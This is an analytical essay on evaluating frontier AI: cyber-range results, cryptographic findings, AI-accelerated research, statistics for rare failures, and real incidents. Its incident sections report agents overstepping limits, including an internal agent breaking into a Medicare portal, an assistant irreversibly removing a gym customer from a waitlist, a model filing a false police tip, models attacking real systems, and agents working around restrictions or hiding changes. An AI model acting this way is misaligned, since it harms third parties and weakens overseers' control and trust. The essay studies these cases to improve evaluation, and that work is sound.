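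When a model crosses a limit, its developer usually adds safeguards and may still release it. In September 2026 OpenAI said that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It still planned a broad release, but would at first give only trusted testers access to the strongest cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Developers may also act before they are sure a model has crossed a limit. Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a biological weapon.

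Safeguards reduce the chance of harm, but it is hard to say by how much. OpenAI tested Astra on forbidden cyber requests written to get around its safeguards, and the model refused 91.5 per cent of them, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have a $1 - 0.915^{10}$, or 59 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once. The actual chance could be lower, because the company might notice and block the account after a few attempts, or higher, because a skilled attacker might have better methods than the test did.

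### The UK's hardest simulated network

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest test network. Unlike AISI's earlier network The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 per cent on this network.

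The institute's earlier limits fell quickly as well:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Expert-level challenges, before April 2025 | No model could complete one |
| Expert-level challenges, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time |
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones, newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower, newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
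| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 attempts |

AISI estimated that The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, would take people about 20 hours. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system and that no model had passed it before. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to build and quotes the institute's head as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". A successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168. That price would do little to limit the number of attempts.

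The test conditions favoured the models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and that no defenders, human or AI, responded to the attacks. The network was small, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position. It also had no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations rely on. A bank with security staff working overnight might detect an intruder long before the fifteenth hour. But the test may also understate the risk, because the models could do better with human guidance or a larger budget.

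The result is therefore strong evidence that capability increased greatly within eight months, but much weaker evidence about how often real attacks would succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol also faced no defenders and failed every time, so favourable conditions alone cannot explain why the newer models succeeded.

### Cryptographic weaknesses

Cryptography is the clearest case where difficult mathematics bears directly on security. Banks, messaging apps and governments protect their data with methods that are safe only as long as certain mathematical problems remain hard to solve. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described better attacks on two algorithms, found with Claude Mythos Preview. The algorithms were HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither finding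 affected systems in use.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI made a joint announcement about a more serious case. Each company had been testing an unreleased model and had independently discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The companies did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer and rely on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

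The expected-harm formula needs a small change for discoveries like these. Someone has to find a weakness only once, and then anyone who learns of it can use it. If $n$ independent attempts each have a chance $p$ of finding it, and its discovery would cause harm $v$, the expected harm is

$$v\,\big(1 - (1-p)^n\big)$$

If a model succeeds in finding a weakness once in a thousand attempts, it has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it in ten attempts, but a 95 per cent chance in 3,000. It would score about 0.1 per cent on a benchmark that allowed one attempt at each problem, and so would look harmless. For research problems, evaluators therefore need to know whether a model can ever succeed and how many attempts an attacker could make, as well as the model's average score.

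This is the best risk-based argument for testing AI on problems that almost nobody can solve. It does not support giving olympiad questions a large weight, because Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses by testing cryptography itself. High scores in general mathematics could at most have been a reason to run those tests.

Even for a confirmed discovery, severity is hard to estimate. On 2 December the US National Security Agency called the findings "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while three federal bodies, including the same agency, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both could be right if the weaknesses endangered state secrets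 but not online shopping. An evaluator would still have to choose a value for $v$, and two reasonable people could choose values a hundred times apart, which would change the expected harm by the same factor.

### AI research as a task

The people who develop leading AI models are a tiny share of the workforce, so workforce weighting gives their tasks almost no weight. But if AI speeds up their work, it may get better at every other task sooner. Suppose that, at the current rate of progress, models will be able to handle most insurance claims in two years. If progress doubles in speed, claims staff have one year to prepare, even though models' current scores on claims-handling tests are the same.

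Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models, and a model may be a poor judge of who led a project. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, but there is too little data to extend the trend that far with confidence. The share of work that Claude leads also does not measure how much faster the research is going.

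METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to measure how fast the company was improving its models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving them on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the supporting figures. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

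Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. The index also combines benchmarks, which mostly have clear answers, so the findings may not apply to more complex real-world work, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). For example, models could be improving twice as fast at coding tests without improving twice as fast at running an office.

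Anthropic's safety framework sets a limit for this risk. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a model crosses it when the company sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that progress had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the limit. On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had reached the limit, based on what it expected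 from future models.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement, but the two scores get opposite results under a pass-or-fail limit. A developer could avoid this by adding safeguards when the upper end of the plausible range crosses the limit. It would then sometimes add them too early, but that is usually less harmful than adding them too late.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

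Cotra argues that doubling the rate of progress requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Progress comes partly from using more computing power to train models and partly from better methods. Suppose each had contributed one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from two to four and computing still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so methods are improving three times as fast as before.

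Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the rate of improvement depends equally on each,

$$\text{rate of improvement} \propto \sqrt{\text{researchers' work} \times \text{computing for experiments}}$$

then tripling it with the same computing takes nine times as much work. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which rises to about ten because new ideas get harder to find as the easier ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. With the lower estimate of 1.4 for overall progress, the same steps give a factor of only about three before any allowance for harder ideas.

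Thomas Kwa of METR argues that AI can write far more code without speeding up research by the same factor, though this is his personal view and some colleagues dispute it. If researchers spend half their time on work that AI cannot speed up, such as deciding which experiment to run, even instant coding can at most double their output. An evaluator who wanted to forecast progress would therefore learn more from testing how well a model chooses experiments than from another coding test.

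### Erdil and Barnett's case for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued the opposite in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025). They argued that research and development has contributed less to economic growth than people usually assume, and that investment in things like machines and buildings has contributed a great deal. AI that could do ordinary jobs would raise output across the whole economy, whereas AI that could do only research would directly affect a small part of it. They also argued that research requires many skills besides abstract reasoning, such as handling equipment and working with colleagues, so an AI that could do all of a researcher's job could also do most other jobs. If they are right, common tasks deserve most of the weight in a forecast of economic effects.

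AI companies' revenue growth since then fits their emphasis on broad use. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But revenue is only a rough measure of value, and a large part of it may come from programming.

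The order of events fits their argument less well. At Anthropic, AI seems to have sped up research considerably while most workers elsewhere still use it for only part of their job. AI research may be unusual because, unlike research in chemistry or medicine, it is done almost entirely on computers and often has measurable results. AI also did not need to take over a researcher's whole job to speed up the work.

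METR's results don't refute Erdil and Barnett's main claim, because METR measured progress on benchmarks, not economic output. Even if most of AI's economic value comes from ordinary work, the speed of AI research affects how soon that value arrives and how long governments have to prepare. A forecaster could weight common tasks by working time to estimate the size of the economic effect, and use separate tests of AI research to estimate its timing.

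### What holds attackers back

The technically difficult part of an attack may not be the main obstacle. Suppose a criminal group can break into 30 companies a month but has enough staff to negotiate ransoms with only 20. An AI that raised break-ins to 300 a month would not increase the group's income. An AI that wrote the negotiating emails would let the group negotiate with all 30. With both, the group could extort 300 companies a month. In biology, the main obstacle may be patient, practical laboratory work that no chatbot can do for a beginner.

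A recent campaign only partly supports this objection. On 31 August 2026, one person directed a few hundred AI agents to attack organisations through flaws that had been public for four days. The attack compromised 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries, according to Ezra and Zhang (2026) in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an investment firm's newsletter that cites the security company GreyNoise. Ezra and Zhang argue that turning a known flaw into a working attack had been the main obstacle, so the technical step did matter. But the agents ran on a cheap model with downloadable weights, which was much less capable than the best models. The number of organisations compromised also does not measure how much damage they suffered.

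The hardest tests of the newest models would have given little warning of this campaign. An evaluator could cover such campaigns by also testing cheap models on moderately difficult attacks, with many targets and a small budget. The tests should include ordinary steps such as sorting stolen files and writing to victims, because a model that improved at these steps could cause more harm even if it got no better at breaking in.

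## Incidents and harm from ordinary use

AI can also cause harm when nobody intends any. Such harm may occur in a very small share of conversations, but a popular chatbot has so many conversations that the total can still be large. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives some of the few public figures, estimating how many ChatGPT users each week show signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

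| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0.03% |

Çelebi reported in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the number at 1.2 billion in September 2026. The column for 1.2 billion users uses the 2025 rates, which may no longer hold. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed. Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

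These figures count people in distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been in distress anyway, and some of the conversations may have helped. The number harmed depends on how often the model responds badly. If it responded badly to 1 per cent of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be 12,000 people a week.

Rare events are also hard to count. Suppose that 5 users in 10,000 have such conversations, and that a classifier finds 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 4.5 real cases and 10 false ones among 10,000 users, so the raw count would be nearly three times the true number. An evaluator can correct for this, but only by measuring the false-positive rate very precisely.

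### Difficult conversations and real traffic

OpenAI also tests its models on conversations it selects because a model is likely to handle them badly. Each of the three tests has more than 1,000 conversations. The table compares an October 2025 update of GPT-5 with the previous version on these tests and in real ChatGPT traffic.

| Topic | Bad responses on the test, before and after | Reduction on the test | Reduction in real traffic |
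|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 23%, 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis and mania | 73%, 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50%, 3% | 94% | about 80% |

A response counts as "bad" here if it does not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines, even if it is not dangerous. Clinicians who rated responses agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

OpenAI says that error rates on its difficult cases do not represent average traffic, so applying the 9 per cent to 1.2 million people, which gives 108,000, is not a sound estimate of how many got a bad response each week. The tests are better for comparing versions of a model, because failures are common enough to measure with a thousand conversations, but two of the three tests showed a larger improvement than real users got. OpenAI published how much the failure rate in real traffic fell but not the rate itself, so outsiders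 cannot calculate how many people still get bad responses.

### What a test without failures can rule out

A developer could instead test a random sample of real requests. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with such a result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

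$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes all 10,000 prompts in a test, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering that upper limit to 1,000 failures would take 3 million prompts without a failure.

A random sample is an inefficient way to look for rare failures. At OpenAI's rates, 10,000 random messages would include about five with signs of suicidal thinking and one with signs of psychosis or mania. An evaluator can do much better by drawing all 10,000 test messages from the kind of conversation that matters. If that kind makes up a share $\pi$ of all use and the model fails on a proportion $p_c$ of it, these failures make up a proportion $\pi p_c$ of all use. With $\pi = 0.0005$ and no failures in 10,000 trials, the limit is

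$$0.0005 \times \frac{3}{10{,}000} = 1.5 \times 10^{-7}$$

or 150 failures in a billion uses instead of 300,000. The evaluator chooses which messages to test by their stakes, then uses their frequency to estimate the number of failures. This works only if the evaluator can find the relevant messages. A classifier that misses people who express their distress indirectly will leave them out of the test as well.

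### Forecasting failures that a test did not find

A pass-or-fail result also leaves out how likely a model is to fail on a given request. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and answer it the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a particular request produces an unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They measure this probability for each request in a small test, then forecast how high it will be for the riskiest request in a much larger deployment.

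The method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of requests, for example 1,000, from the same source as the requests the model will get in use.
2. Estimate each request's elicitation probability $p$, either by running it many times or from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular harmful output.
3. Convert each $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

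The line has the form

$$\psi(n) \approx \alpha + \beta \ln n$$

where $\psi(n)$ is the score that one request in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. Under fairly general conditions the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives this line.

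Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The second probability is the square root of the first, so its logarithm is half as large. If this pattern continues, the riskiest request in 10,000 has a chance of about 3 per cent, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 18 per cent. A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test requests once would probably not have seen the behaviour.

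Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off, but mostly for probabilities so small that they missed by under two percentage points.

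Small risks can add up over many requests, as they do when an attacker makes many attempts. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the chance of at least one failure across all the requests, which they found could be high even when no single request was likely to cause one. Their forecasts from 1,000 requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

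In a case closer to ordinary use, they generated 100,000 sets of instructions like those a business might give a model, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant. They forecast how likely the model was to choose answers that increased its power or kept it from being shut down. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, but by 14 points when no instructions in the small test had made the unwanted answer more likely than not. The questions were multiple choice, and a model may behave differently when it can act freely.

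The forecasts covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, but going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend that far, but they did not check. They also assumed that future requests would resemble the test requests. The method therefore makes a usage-weighted sample more informative about rare failures, but it cannot account for a new kind of use.

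### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it. They say the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, coached people to harm themselves and helped users plan violent attacks. Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private lawsuits.

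OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It mentioned its parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states' claims are allegations that a court may reject.

A test of olympiad problems would have caught none of the alleged failures. A usage-weighted test might have caught the dangerous medical advice, because people often ask chatbots about their health and doctors could grade the answers. It would probably have missed the conversations about suicide, delusions and violence, because these make up a very small share of messages.

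A test of single messages could also miss failures that develop over time. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes work to keep safeguards reliable in long conversations and when a person starts a new chat after expressing suicidal intent in an earlier one. Longer conversations are more likely to include a failure even if the model doesn't get worse as they go on. If it responded safely to 99.9 per cent of messages and its failures were independent, it would have a 39 per cent chance of failing at least once in 500 messages. OpenAI has since built a test from long conversations based on real situations, and estimated in October 2025 that its latest models were over 95 per cent reliable in longer conversations. This test takes its material from ordinary use but weights conversations by their stakes.

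### Agents that caused harm during routine work

In June 2026 an agent OpenAI was running internally received a request to research medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from an Australian health institute and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

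A usage-weighted test would include research requests like this one, but an evaluator who graded only the finished report might have given the agent a high mark for finding data that others had missed. A hard-problem test in cybersecurity could have shown that the agent could break into a website, but not that it would do so when asked only for research. To catch this failure, an evaluator would need to give agents ordinary tasks, put some of the useful data off limits, and grade what the agents do as well as what they produce.

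A smaller incident involved a much more common task. ASD (2026), the Australian government agency responsible for cybersecurity, describes an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. A usage-weighted test with a simulated booking site could well have caught this if some of the classes were full, but a test made up of mathematics problems would not have.

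In July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Detectives might have spent time on the tip or contacted the victim's family if the site had forwarded it.

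The evaluation itself caused this failure, because it ran on a real website. A test of hard problems would not have included the task, because filling in a form is easy. A test that sampled web pages by how often people visit them would rarely have included a police tip form either. An evaluator could find such failures more safely by building copies of sensitive forms, such as those for tax returns or emergency calls, and testing the model on the copies.

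Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the false tip with other cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Anthropic judged that the cases in the report had minimal real-world effects. It attributes most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. A benchmark that gives credit only for finished tasks would reward this behaviour, because an agent that stops and reports a problem scores zero, the same as one that does nothing.

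### Tests that replay real events

Developers can also turn records of past events into tests. In the simplest version, a new model writes the next reply in a real conversation, and graders compare it with the original reply. This keeps the mix of requests realistic but works less well for long conversations. The user's later messages responded to the old model, so they may no longer make sense after the new model's first reply, and the evaluator then needs a simulated user.

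Several of Anthropic's Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later edited the record of one exercise to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then tested the model again. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. The mistaken instructions therefore do not fully explain what the model did.

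Anthropic believes this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. If so, a usage-weighted test would have missed it. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes other failures that are closer to office work, in which agents altered records, hid a change to a program or mislabelled a transcript. It suggests that developers use such cases to measure similar failures. Such tests start from behaviour that someone has already seen, so they are better at checking whether a known problem has returned than at finding a new one.

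### What incident records leave out

Nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, is voluntary. A company that looked less carefully or published less would appear to have a better record. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it went back over billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed the Australian government 83 days after the breach, which the prime minister said was "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip after 81 days. Because of such delays, any count of incidents from the most recent months is likely to be too low.

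Most reports also lack a denominator, the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* is a rare exception. It reports that Anthropic found four incidents in which models had reached the open internet, about one per 120 million transcripts. But most of those transcripts may have had nothing to do with hacking exercises. The relevant denominator is the number of exercises with an accidental internet connection, which could be small enough to make the failure rate high. For the lawsuits, the denominator would be the number of vulnerable people who used ChatGPT, and researchers would also need to know how many of them would have come to harm without it.

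Incident records are also more likely to include harm that has a date and an identifiable victim. Deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, usually has neither. Suppose junior accountants who rely on AI gradually go from spotting 90 per cent of the errors in a set of accounts to 80 per cent. No single day's work would count as an incident, and the AI might have made no mistakes. An employer might notice only when the AI was unavailable or wrong. To measure the effect, researchers would have to test the same people without AI over several years and compare them with similar people who had used it less. Usage data could help them choose which skills to test, because people are most likely to lose the skills they used to practise every day.
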